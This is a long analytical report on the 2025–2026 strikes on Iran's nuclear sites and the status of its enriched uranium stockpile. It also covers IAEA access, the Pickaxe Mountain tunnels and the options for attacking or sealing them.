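Grossi probably had the better argument. Centrifuges can fail at a level of shaking far below what it takes to crack rock, so machines outside the 17-metre radius could still have been damaged. They were also exposed to blast pressure coming through the passages. One expert told the Times that if intense fires had followed, Iran might be left with little equipment to recover. The DIA report was the earliest and least confident of the American assessments, and by July officials had come to see Fordow as the worst damaged of the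 three sites.

But his conclusion assumes the machines were running that night. If Iran had shut down the cascades in an orderly way during the nine days of Israeli attacks, the rotors would have been stationary when the bombs fell. A stationary rotor should survive much more shaking than a spinning one, although a strong enough blast wave would still wreck it. Public accounts of the strike don't establish whether the cascades were running.

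The IAEA's formal language remained more cautious than Grossi's own. Its September 2025 report, quoted in Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, says the plant "is expected to have suffered very significant damage", almost the same words the agency had used on 23 June. Later that September, Grossi said that almost all of the sensitive equipment at Fordow had been destroyed. Inspectors had not been inside in the meantime, so his firmer wording reflects confidence in the inference, and perhaps information from governments, rather than direct observation.

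The strikes at least disabled the plant, though it is harder to tell whether the centrifuges still work. Fordow can't operate for long without ventilation, and the bombs hit the shafts that provided it. The Israeli commission could therefore call the plant inoperable without contradicting the DIA's claim that centrifuges had survived. CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions* similarly concluded in June 2025 that enrichment was very unlikely to resume there soon, whether or not the site was completely destroyed.

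### How long was the delay?

An estimate of how many months or years the strikes set Iran back means little unless it specifies which capability Iran would have to regain. Before the war, according to CSIS, American intelligence thought Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in one to two weeks, and would then need at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. The Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. An attack that delayed a deliverable weapon might barely delay a crude device, and vice versa.

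CSIS estimated, under two scenarios, how long Iran would need after the strikes to make about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, enough for one weapon. Both scenarios assume Iran had thousands of centrifuges stored outside the bombed plants.

- **Iran can still reach its 60% stockpile.** It installs nine cascades of IR-6 centrifuges in about six weeks and enriches enough for the first weapon in another 5 to 10 days. CSIS puts the total at one to three months.
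- **The 20% and 60% uranium is destroyed or buried.** Iran has to start from 2–5% uranium and needs 15 to 20 cascades. CSIS estimates at least 6 to 12 months.

The second estimate looks low when its steps are added up. CSIS allows six months to a year to rebuild capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to set up the cascades and one to two months to enrich the uranium. Done one after another, these steps take 9 to 17 months, so Iran could meet the estimate only by doing much of the work in parallel. CSIS calls any such estimate highly speculative.

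Neither scenario requires any machine at Fordow to have survived. The DIA's estimate of a "few months" could therefore be right even if the plant was a total loss, provided Iran kept its uranium and had spare centrifuges. A former UN inspector quoted in The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran's nuclear program back by months* (2025) warned that Iran could still "break out and produce weapon-grade uranium". Ratcliffe's statement that rebuilding facilities would take years could also be right, because Iran might not need to rebuild them to make a bomb. In September, Grossi said that Fordow's equipment was nearly all gone but that Iran could enrich its existing stockpile to 90% within weeks if it chose to.

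Fortune reported that the White House answered the leak by citing the Israeli commission's longer estimate, but the commission had said the setback could last indefinitely only if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. CSIS also suggests that the two allies had different expectations of how Iran would recover. Israeli intelligence reportedly expected Iran to abandon the bombed sites and work elsewhere, while American officials seemed to expect it to repair them.

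The remaining difference is between the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years and the DIA's of a few months. They may really disagree about the same damage, or the Pentagon may have counted the time to restore the whole programme and the DIA the time to build a first bomb. The Pentagon did not publish its assumptions, so outsiders cannot tell. American University's essay calls the condition of Fordow a puzzle, meaning that enough evidence would solve it. It calls the long-term delay a mystery, which no amount of evidence would solve, because the delay depends on decisions that Iran's leaders had not yet made.

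### Fordow since the strike

Images in RFE/RL's *New Satellite Images Show Activity At Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site* (2025) show that by 29 June a crane had arrived alongside the excavators above the shafts, and vehicles were parked along a newly built path. The War Zone reported that the Institute for Science and International Security thought one excavator was probably preparing a place to lower cameras or people into the holes.

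By mid-July Iran had built more access roads and levelled the ground near both groups of craters. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Iran Update* says soil covered all the craters by then, though it was unclear whether Iran had filled them completely. It also cites an expert who judged that Iran had reached the eastern tunnel entrance by 1 July, though it was not clear that anyone could enter the tunnel. Albright and colleagues date the probable damage inspections to late July, so some of the soil cover may have been temporary.

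The crane and heavy machinery had gone by 2 November 2025. Images from that day show filled holes, tunnel entrances still packed with earth, and a new road inside the outer fence that does not seem to lead anywhere important. Albright and colleagues conclude that the entrances had probably not been used, and that Iran would have to repair or rebuild the ventilation before it could restart the plant. CSIS had thought Iran was filling the craters to prevent further collapse, and saw "no dash to resume enrichment".

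The lack of work at the site is good evidence that Fordow was not enriching uranium in late 2025, but much weaker evidence about the condition of the halls. Iran would leave a wrecked plant alone, and it might do the same with a repairable one if it expected the bombers to come back. If Iran did get a camera down one of the holes in July, it may have known for more than a year whether the plant could be repaired.

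On 4 July 2026, the Israeli news site ynet's *העבודות באתר האיראני הסודי, והחשש* (2026) reported almost no visible activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, but continued construction at Pickaxe Mountain. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began that February. If Fordow was one of them, anyone who enters it now will have to distinguish the 2025 damage from the 2026 damage.

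### What an inspection would settle

In September 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for over a year, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported. Iran answered that normal inspections were "materially impracticable" under continuous aggression, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). The agency still had no access in November, when Murphy reported on the next board meeting.

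It remains unverified whether the halls are intact, how many centrifuges survived, whether Iran removed any before the strike, whether there is enriched uranium inside, and whether anyone has been in since. An inspection could answer most of this fairly quickly once Iran had cleared a tunnel and made it safe. Inspectors would see at once whether the roof had come down. They last visited on 10 June 2025 and could compare what is left with their record of 16 installed cascades. Empty mountings would suggest that Iran had taken machines away, and broken rotors would confirm Grossi's assessment. A centrifuge that looked sound would need closer examination, because a bent rotor or damaged bearing may not be visible from outside. Inspectors could also count, weigh and sample any uranium containers.

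Even a complete inventory of the wreckage at Fordow would not establish how long the strikes set Iran back. Iran has not let the IAEA monitor its centrifuge production since early 2021, so the inventory would not show how many centrifuges Iran has elsewhere.

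## What survived the strikes, and where does the programme stand?

As of October 2026, not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching uranium, according to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran’s uranium enrichment programme* (2026). But Iran probably still has much of its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, an unknown number of centrifuges it never installed, and many of the people who know how to build more centrifuges. The second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, seems to have changed this surprisingly little.

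### Where is the uranium?

Iran has not told the IAEA how much of its 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium survived or where it is. By the agency's standard of 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, about 42 kg of this material is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, and the whole stockpile is enough for ten.

The most detailed public estimate of where Iran's highly enriched uranium is now comes from the Institute for Science and International Security. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the Institute thinks 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. The Isfahan share would be enough for six bombs and the Fordow share for nearly two. Natanz could hold anywhere from 74 to 176 kg, depending on how much is at the other two sites.

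Nobody has measured any of this material since the strikes, and other estimates differ. In March 2026 Grossi estimated that Isfahan held "a bit more than 200 kg", with some also at Natanz. He has said that 18 blue containers, which the agency believes held about 200 kg, entered a tunnel at Isfahan on 9 June 2025, four days before the bombing began. The Institute's estimate may also include material that was already in the tunnels.

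Some sources give much higher figures for Isfahan. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote just after the American strike that inspectors had verified at least 408 kg there. That is almost certainly the national total from a few weeks earlier, since Iran was producing over 34 kg a month and would have had about 408 kg in mid-May. Similarly, Ynet says the IAEA estimated in February 2026 that Isfahan held 440 kg, which is the total for the whole country in June 2025.

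The Institute's figure of 80 kilograms for Fordow is plausible. The plant made that much in a little over two months at its final rate, so about that amount would be there if Iran shipped the product out every couple of months. NEWSru.co.il reported on 1 September 2026 that the Institute had identified a previously unknown uranium store at Natanz, at a secret military site that the strikes had not damaged.

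Iran may have moved some of the uranium since. Grossi said in July the agency believed the stocks were still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). But American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan material through a narrow access point. Constant surveillance of Isfahan makes a large removal risky for Iran, though a small one would be harder to spot.

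### Why cylinders are easier to save than a plant

Most of the 60% uranium is stored as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. If Grossi's 18 containers held 200 kg, each held about 11 kg of uranium. Four would hold enough for a bomb, and about 40 would hold the entire stockpile. The whole stockpile weighs only about 650 kg, including the fluorine. As a solid, it would take up roughly 130 litres, less than a bathtub, although operators have to divide it among small containers.

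A cylinder of uranium can also sit in an unpowered, unventilated tunnel for years, whereas centrifuges stop working if they lose power, cooling or alignment. Iran could therefore move its uranium between shelters in days, which it could not do with a running plant.

Bombs can bury or scatter uranium, but they don't destroy the uranium-235. If a cylinder breaks, its contents react with moisture in the air to form a toxic and corrosive mixture. Iran would have to collect this mixture and process it chemically before it could enrich the uranium again. Iran Watch says that if the stockpile is under debris, recovering all of it may be too dangerous or impractical. If Iran lost half of the stockpile, it would still have enough for about five bombs.

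### The damage at Natanz

Natanz had most of Iran's centrifuges. The Institute estimated in September 2025 that the strikes had destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 installed machines, according to Iran International. About 2,800 of these were at Fordow, and almost all the rest were at Natanz.

At Natanz, Israel destroyed the smaller, above-ground pilot plant and cut the power to the main plant, whose enrichment halls are buried under a layer of earth and concrete rather than a mountain. The United States dropped its two MOPs on the site nine days later. Albright and colleagues compared the resulting hole with an old photograph of the plant under construction and found that the hole was directly above one of the halls. They concluded that the bombs had probably gone straight into it.

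If Grossi was right that the blackout wrecked the centrifuges, they were already mostly ruined when the bombs fell. An attacker who can ruin a plant by bombing its substation does not need to reach the hall.

By November 2025 Iran had filled and capped the hole but had not repaired the electrical system. It had also scattered at least 19 cooling units around the complex, probably to protect them from another attack. The plant would have needed those units in place to enrich uranium.

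### The damage at Isfahan

Strikes in June 2025 wrecked two above-ground facilities at Isfahan. One turned natural uranium into the hexafluoride that centrifuges need, and the other could turn enriched uranium into metal, the form used in the core of a bomb. Five months later, Iran had done little there beyond clearing roads and fencing off ruins.

Losing the conversion plant limits Iran in the long run, because a new enrichment programme would eventually need more hexafluoride. It does not prevent Iran from enriching the 60% stockpile further, because that uranium is already hexafluoride. Losing the uranium metal building matters more for a quick bomb, though Iran would need a much smaller workshop for a few weapons than for an industrial programme.

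Accounts differ on how badly the tunnels were damaged. Murphy reports that they appear largely unscathed. Albright and colleagues describe them in one place as heavily damaged and in another as damaged to an unknown extent that "could be severe". Satellite images had shown damage only to the entrances. The Institute said the Tomahawk missiles may have carried newer warheads able to do more damage inside, but the Pentagon did not answer its questions about this. There is no good public evidence that the attack reached the uranium.

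### Spare centrifuges, parts and people

The IAEA lost sight of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, so nobody outside Iran knows how many machines Iran had in storage when the bombing started. Iran would not need many to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A cascade of 174 IR-6 machines, the size Iran used at Fordow, delivers about 1,000 SWU a year at the low end of Holdren's range. Enriching enough 60% uranium to 90% for one bomb takes about 125 SWU, or about 60 if Iran leaves the tails at 20% enrichment. A single cascade, once it was running properly, could therefore produce enough for a bomb in three to six weeks.

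Making new centrifuges in quantity is harder. Albright and colleagues judged in November 2025 that Iran could not do it at the time. The component factory at Karaj was still in ruins, and Iran would have to import many of the materials and machines it needed despite reinstated UN sanctions.

Iran has recovered from this kind of damage before. An explosion that the Institute for Science and International Security attributes to Israeli sabotage hit Iran's centrifuge assembly centre at Natanz in July 2020, and a drone attack damaged Karaj in June 2021. By January 2022 Iran had moved some of the manufacturing to Isfahan, and it later repaired Karaj. The Institute's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) showed small signs of another attempt in January 2026, with a new roof and cleared access at bombed buildings associated with centrifuge manufacturing. However, the roof may only be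 there to hide salvage work from satellites.

Expertise is the hardest thing to assess. Israel killed nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the 2026 attacks killed more of the programme's personnel. Few Iranians ever knew how to design a warhead, and Iran may have lost those who did. Many more know how to build and run centrifuges after two decades of practice. "The capability is largely still there," Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times, as Ynet reported in August 2026.

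### The second war

The nuclear side of the 2026 war, up to the start of December, went roughly as follows:

- **28 February:** The United States and Israel attack Iran. President Trump names preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon as a main objective.
- **3 March:** Israel announces that it has bombed Min Zadai, a partly underground site near Tehran where it says scientists were developing weapon components.
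- **10 March:** Strikes hit Imam Hussein University, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guards.
- **Late April:** A ceasefire is in place.
- **Mid-June:** The two governments sign a preliminary deal. American officials say it requires Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States will waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).
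- **22 June:** Vice President Vance says Iran has agreed to invite inspectors back. Iran denies making any new commitment.
- **July:** Fighting resumes.
- **October:** Vance demands a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity.
- **November:** Talks stall over the uranium, and Trump considers new strikes.

The attackers hit several key nuclear sites again, according to *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ynet refers to repeated strikes on all three principal sites over the two years, so it is unclear whether the attackers bombed Fordow itself in the second war.

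The Institute's satellite analysis, published in early May, found little new damage to the enrichment plants, because they were already in ruins and Iran had not repaired them. The Jerusalem Post reported that the attackers had concentrated instead on sites where Iran might turn enriched uranium into a weapon. Besides Min Zadai, these included Taleghan 2, a fortified building at the Parchin military complex with links to explosives research, and Malek Ashtar University in Tehran. The tunnels at Isfahan were a different problem, because General Caine had already said they were too deep for the MOP.

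The Institute concluded that these attacks had probably added significantly to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. American intelligence disagreed. Three sources told Reuters (*War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability*, 2026) that the estimated time had not changed since the previous summer and that the new attacks had focused on conventional military targets.

Both could be right about the damage. Iran can work on the warhead while it recovers and enriches the uranium, so a delay to one job delays the whole project only if that job finishes last. The intelligence agencies have not made their reasoning public, but they may have thought the uranium work would take the longest, or that the sites Israel bombed were less important.

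### Dilution, export or neither

The June deal seemed to offer a way to handle the stockpile. Diluting it with less enriched uranium would undo much of the centrifuges' work. If Iran diluted it to 5%, enriching it back to 90% would take about twelve times as much work as enriching it from 60%, and a single hidden cascade would no longer be enough to make a bomb quickly.

But dilution reassures other governments only if somebody can check it, and the two sides disagreed about inspections within days. AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026) reported Vance's announcement that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return. The same day, Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) reported that the Iranian spokesman Esmail Baghaei had said cooperation would continue only under the existing framework. That framework had kept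 inspectors out of the bombed sites for a year.

Washington had earlier demanded that Iran give up enrichment altogether, but its position became less clear in the autumn. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) noted that Vance might have been retreating from this demand, or might only have been describing a first step. His call for cuts was also odd, since a country with no working plants has no capacity to cut. Murphy suggests that any reduction would have to be measured against Iran's enrichment purity, output or number of sites before June 2025.

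RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that in November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would stay in the country. Iran also raised the prospect of enriching to 90%, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that by 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile and mediators were warning of renewed conflict. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) was somewhat more hopeful about a deal, but named the same two obstacles, the uranium and access for inspectors.

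### The missing inspectors and the missing plant

Until June 2025 the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. It used measurements, seals and cameras to keep an unbroken record of where the nuclear material was, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge. The inspectors withdrew for their own safety in late June, and Iran then suspended cooperation. In March 2026 Grossi said the agency had lost this continuity (Axios, *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles*, 2026). Restoring it would mean finding and measuring all the material again, which former officials called a "heavy slog" (Furlong, *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*).

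In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, which Reuters saw, the agency called its lack of information about the enriched uranium and lack of access to check it "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

The report singled out the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran declared on the eve of the 2025 war. The IAEA had been raising concerns about it since at least February. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and it does not know the design because Iran has not supplied the plans. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, and the Institute reached the same conclusion. If so, Iran may have a place for centrifuges in the same complex as more than half of its uranium enriched to 60%. The plant may equally be an empty hall, since Iran declared it without giving any details.

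Iran's stated reasons for refusing access include security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The security argument has some force, because inspectors were inside Fordow three days before Israel attacked, and a report confirming where the uranium is would help anyone planning another strike. But the refusal also prevents anyone from checking that Iran isn't building a bomb, which is one reason Trump was considering another strike.

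### How the 2025 estimates have held up

More than 17 months after the American strike, Iran has no known working enrichment plant. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could recover in a few months if it tried. The lack of a known plant doesn't refute that estimate, because there is no public evidence that Iran made an all-out attempt.

The American estimate of "up to a year" is the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. In May 2026, when a countdown from June 2025 would have had only a month or two left, Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* described the assessment as still roughly one year. In the agencies' view, Iran had hardly shortened that time since June 2025.

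Other estimates were longer. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, cites a CIA judgement that Iran would need at least 12 to 24 months to build its first warhead, and outside experts who expected 8 to 12 months. These estimates remain untested for the same reason. The evidence so far better supports Ratcliffe's narrower claim that the key facilities would take years to rebuild. Iran had barely begun to repair Natanz or Fordow by November 2025, though that may have been by choice.

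Trump's claim that the strikes "obliterated" their targets has held up well for the plants but badly for the programme. Eight months after making it, he started a war partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb. The White House saw no contradiction. A spokeswoman quoted by the Miami Herald said the first operation had obliterated the nuclear facilities and the second had destroyed the defence industry that Iran used as a shield for its nuclear ambitions. Her explanation still implies that Iran had something left to shield after the first operation.

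### What the strikes bought

Defenders of the strikes can point to a large drop in how quickly Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium. Before June 2025, its plants needed only days, in theory, to finish enriching the 60% stockpile to weapons grade. Afterwards, according to the Institute, there was "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. Iran would first have to recover the material and set up centrifuges elsewhere.

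Critics reply that the strikes destroyed the part of the programme Iran needed least. The uranium stockpile was the hardest part to replace, since Fordow would have needed more than a year to produce it even at its record rate, and most of it probably survived. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in March 2026 that the attacks may even have increased the threat, compared with a situation in which the IAEA had full access.

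Detecting a move towards a bomb now depends largely on whether spies and satellites can replace the inspectors. They can probably detect the reconstruction of a plant like Natanz, and Israel has repeatedly shown how deeply it has penetrated the Iranian programme. A single cascade in an existing tunnel would be much harder to detect. In 2025 inspectors visiting Fordow would probably have noticed within days or weeks if Iran had begun enriching to 90%. Iran is now further from a bomb than it was then, but other governments would probably get less warning if it decided to build one.

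## How did Iran and the United States adapt after the strikes?

Iran responded to the strikes mostly by relying on more rock and soil for protection. It kept building a tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, beside the ruined Natanz plant, and blocked the entrances to its existing tunnels. The United States is replacing the giant bombs it dropped, but at Isfahan it has turned to the cheaper method of trying to keep Iran out of the halls instead of attacking them.

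President Trump has threatened Pickaxe repeatedly since July 2026. On the eve of the November midterm elections, he said that attacking it was "not a big deal" and could be done within an hour (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). He had not attacked it by 4 November, when Cook (2026) reported in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that the United States had spared the site in both June 2025 and the campaign that began in February 2026.

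### A workshop moves underground

Pickaxe began as a replacement for the centrifuge assembly building at Natanz that an explosion wrecked in July 2020. The old building, which stood above ground, could have produced about 6,000 advanced centrifuges a year, according to an Institute for Science and International Security estimate cited in Noon Post's *Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Two months after the explosion, Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, announced that Iran was building a bigger building "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz".

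The main enrichment halls at Natanz are only about eight metres below the surface. The halls in the new Natanz tunnel complex would be deeper than Fordow's, according to *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022). Centrifuge assembly is still the only purpose Iran has declared for the complex. A Western intelligence official told Albright and his colleagues that Iran was also building an enrichment plant there, but they could not confirm this. CSIS adds that Iran might use the space to replace the uranium conversion and metal workshops it lost at Isfahan.

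The mountain holds two tunnel networks. The new one has four entrances, two on the east and two on the west. The other is smaller and dates from 2007. Iran has never explained it and would not let the IAEA visit. In *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes*, Albright and Burkhard (2025) think Iran probably built it as an emergency store for uranium or centrifuge equipment. It lay dormant for more than a decade until work resumed around 2020. A wall now surrounds both networks, and PBS's *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* describes anti-aircraft batteries and Revolutionary Guards protecting a site of 2.7 square kilometres.

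### How much rock?

No plan of the tunnels has become public, so outsiders estimate the depth of rock above them from the shape of the mountain. Noon Post puts the western entrances at about 1,512 metres above sea level, the eastern ones at about 1,445 metres, and the ridge above them at about 1,590 metres. A level tunnel from the west would pass under 78 metres of rock, and one from the east under 145 metres. If the two sides connect, the tunnels may slope to make up the 67-metre difference in height, or Iran may have built halls on several levels. According to Croucher, the Institute's latest elevation study hints at several levels.

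In 2023 analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies suggested a depth of 80 to 100 metres. CSIS says that estimates in this range rely on the volume of spoil, the rock that Iran has dug out and dumped outside. It fairly objects that a tunnel produces as much spoil whether it slopes up, slopes down or runs level, so the volume doesn't show how deep the tunnel is. Estimates from elevation avoid this problem, but they depend on the slope of the tunnels, which nobody outside Iran knows.

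Sources also disagree about the rock. CSIS calls it granite, while Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran’s nuclear centrifuges from bombing* says it is andesite, a volcanic rock, with bands of limestone. The type of rock matters less than how cracked it is, because an MOP would probably stop about 5 metres into any strong rock with few cracks. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* notes that water flows steadily out of one of the eastern tunnels, possibly because of unexpected geology. Water usually gets through hard rock along fractures, so at least part of the mountain may be weaker than intact granite.

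Even so, nobody will collapse the halls through the rock with conventional bombs. The rule from nuclear testing used earlier for Fordow gives a rough estimate of the explosive needed. The table assumes that each bomb stops 5 metres down and releases the energy of 5 tonnes of TNT, and that all the bombs explode together at one point.

| Estimate of overburden | Energy needed to damage rock at that depth | Equivalent in MOPs |
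|---|---|---|
| 78 m (level tunnel from the west) | about 390 tonnes of TNT | 78 |
| 100 m (the Institute's minimum) | about 860 tonnes | 171 |
| 145 m (level tunnel from the east) | about 2,700 tonnes | 549 |

### The surge of 2026

CSIS studied Pickaxe using six years of satellite radar images, which it checked against photographs. Roads, buildings and vehicles reflect radar more strongly than flat desert does, so changes between images show where people have been working. Iran excavated heavily from 2020 to April 2024, and a quieter period followed. Since January 2026, every road on the site has been busy at once, with more traffic than at any time since Iran began the project.

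The area of freshly exposed soil has shrunk over the same months. Crews have been paving roads, pouring concrete around the portals and carting away spoil. CSIS infers that Iran has moved from cutting rock to fitting out the interior.

Iran has also changed the tunnel portals. CSIS describes them as U-shaped, so that a missile cannot fly straight down the tunnel and a blast outside weakens before it gets in. Iran has built extensions in front of some portals and covered the extensions with rock.

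The newer radar record puts the surge in construction half a year after the bombing of June 2025, which suggests it was not simply a reaction to the strikes. Iran was by then expecting another attack, and early in 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that it was using the delay to protect the complex in a hurry. CSIS had reported in October 2025 that work at the site had sped up since the strikes, but Albright and colleagues saw no acceleration in the same months, and the radar record fits their account better. In the memorandum of 17 June 2026, Iran undertook to keep its nuclear programme as it was, but CSIS found that construction continued at a high rate.

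In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain the previous autumn. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this from its images. Trump was no surer. "They may have, we don't have it on record," he said, according to Sutherland and Cleary (2026), in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*

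CSIS doubts that Iran could be enriching uranium there yet, because building work was continuing, the only vehicles it could see were construction vehicles, and security inside the perimeter had not tightened. These are good reasons to think that no plant is running, but much weaker evidence against storage, since centrifuges in crates need little more than floor space and a covered truck could have brought them. Noon Post notes that the published reports do not specify which of the two tunnel networks Israel meant.

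The best reason to doubt the move is that Israel and the United States went to war with Iran a few months after it supposedly happened and did not attack Pickaxe. According to Trevithick, Albright wrote in July that he had recently heard this was because nothing inside was valuable enough. But Israel may have reached its conclusion later, or the attackers may have thought they could not reach the machines.

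### Could the Fordow plan work again?

At Fordow the United States aimed at ventilation shafts that Iran had already dug, so it did not have to break through 80 metres of rock. The thicker rock at Pickaxe would therefore matter less if the site also had a shaft to aim at, and it may have one. Noon Post reports that in July 2024 the Institute identified a probable ventilation site near the eastern entrances. A road climbs to it, and power lines go underground near it. Two years later the Institute listed it among the complex's visible weak points, along with the western entrances, the power lines and the support area.

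No public source confirms that it is a shaft or where it leads. The planners of the Fordow strike had studied their target for more than 15 years, and inspectors had been inside it, but no inspector has entered Pickaxe. American intelligence agencies have presumably watched the excavation from the start and may know far more than outsiders. But Pickaxe was still unfinished when Iran learned how the Americans got into Fordow, so Iran could add bends or blast doors to a shaft, or move it. CSIS expects Iran to have applied the lesson.

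Trevithick suggests other ways to attack the tunnels. MOPs might reach stretches that run closer to the surface than the halls do, especially with fuzes that detect when a bomb has broken into an open space. Planners would first have to know where those stretches were. The Pentagon has also asked for money to improve 2,000-pound glide bombs for use against bunkers, and the improved bombs might be able to hit an entrance almost horizontally. A U-shaped portal is a fairly good defence against such a strike.

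### Closing a site instead of destroying it

The United States had already tried a simpler approach at Isfahan in June 2025, when it fired Tomahawk missiles at the site, including the entrances to tunnels too deep for the MOP. This approach did not work for long. Albright and colleagues judged in November 2025 that Iran had probably gained some access to the northern entrance before the end of June, barely a week after the missiles hit it. Crews then piled earth in front of the entrance again while they rebuilt its side walls and apparently sprayed the slope above with concrete. They had removed most of the earth by late July, and vehicles were soon using the entrance regularly.

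Iran also made that entrance harder to hit. By November it had put up two barriers, each up to about 4 metres thick, which the Institute calls "Cruise Missile Chicane Barriers". They are apparently meant to stop a missile from flying straight at the door, and vehicles now have to take a curved route around them. The southern entrance was still full of soil.

Keeping a tunnel closed for longer requires further strikes. Trevithick describes how the United States could watch the collapsed entrances and strike any machine or crew that tries to clear them, and says it now uses this tactic at Isfahan. In theory, this could keep a site shut indefinitely, unless the site had a hidden exit. The tactic would be easier if the first strike collapsed a length of tunnel and not just the portal, because Iran would then need longer to dig through.

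The effect of a long closure also depends on what Iran has put inside. Centrifuges and their supporting equipment may deteriorate if nobody can maintain them, so a closure could cause some of the damage that bombing would, but it would not damage stored uranium.

Supporters of military action have accepted that this kind of functional defeat may be enough. According to Croucher, a task force of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a hawkish Washington group, defines success at Pickaxe as leaving it "inoperable and inaccessible", or merely under close watch by intelligence services. CSIS is more pessimistic and considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable. The two views partly concern operations of different sizes, since hitting an excavator takes far less than a new campaign against the whole programme. But each strike would still be an attack on another country's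 territory, and the United States would have to be willing to carry it out during a ceasefire or negotiations.

### Why Iran buried its own doors

In January 2026 Iran began to undo its work at Isfahan by filling the tunnel entrances with soil. A satellite image from 24 January showed the door of the middle tunnel. Five days later soil covered the door completely, and a line of loaded dump trucks was on the road to the entrances (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026, *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex*). The northern entrance was still open then, but Iran filled it soon afterwards, before the war began on 28 February.

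Iran seemed to be using soil as protection, as it had at Fordow in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security thought it would dampen an air strike and hinder a raid to seize or destroy enriched uranium.

The soil blocking a tunnel keeps out Iranians as well as commandos. To reopen the tunnel, Iran has to bring in excavators and trucks and work in the open, where satellites will see them and aircraft can hit them. The digging also reveals when Iran wants something from inside. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a uranium store, but not for a working plant, which needs people and deliveries every day.

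At Pickaxe, Iran covered the entrances of the 2007 tunnels with concrete slabs in August 2025, then with layers of cement, soil and rock. By November, dirt blocked both portals. Albright and colleagues thought this looked like an attempt to lock something away, and wondered whether Iran had moved uranium there from Natanz during the June war. Their evidence for a move is thin, consisting of a satellite photograph of one truck leaving the area on 18 June. They also suggest that Iran may have wanted to make a future inspection harder.

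The newer network was still under construction, so Iran could not seal it without stopping work. After the war began, Iran piled enough material at the two eastern entrances to keep vehicles from getting in quickly, but as of May 2026 the Institute had seen no such barrier at the western ones. Dump trucks were going in and out on that side on 21 June, three weeks before Trump said of Pickaxe, "We see no activity there."

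### Bombs and soldiers

The United States dropped 14 MOPs, its best bunker-busting weapon, on Fordow and Natanz in one night. The Air Force originally ordered 20. It may have bought more after that, but the size of the stock is secret, and CSIS describes it as limited. Another attack on the scale of Fordow would take a dozen. Replacements are due in 2028. The Air Force is also acquiring a successor, the GBU-76/B Next Generation Penetrator, which Trevithick does not expect to enter service for some time.

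A nuclear weapon could reach the halls. Croucher cites the National Research Council's finding that a 300-kiloton penetrating warhead could severely damage tunnels in granite about 150 metres down, though the warhead could not penetrate deep enough to contain its blast and fallout. On 15 October 2026 Trump said he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war, according to The News International's *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump* (2026). Two weeks later the commentator Tucker Carlson wrote, without giving evidence, that a nuclear strike might be days away. The White House said he had no insight into its planning.

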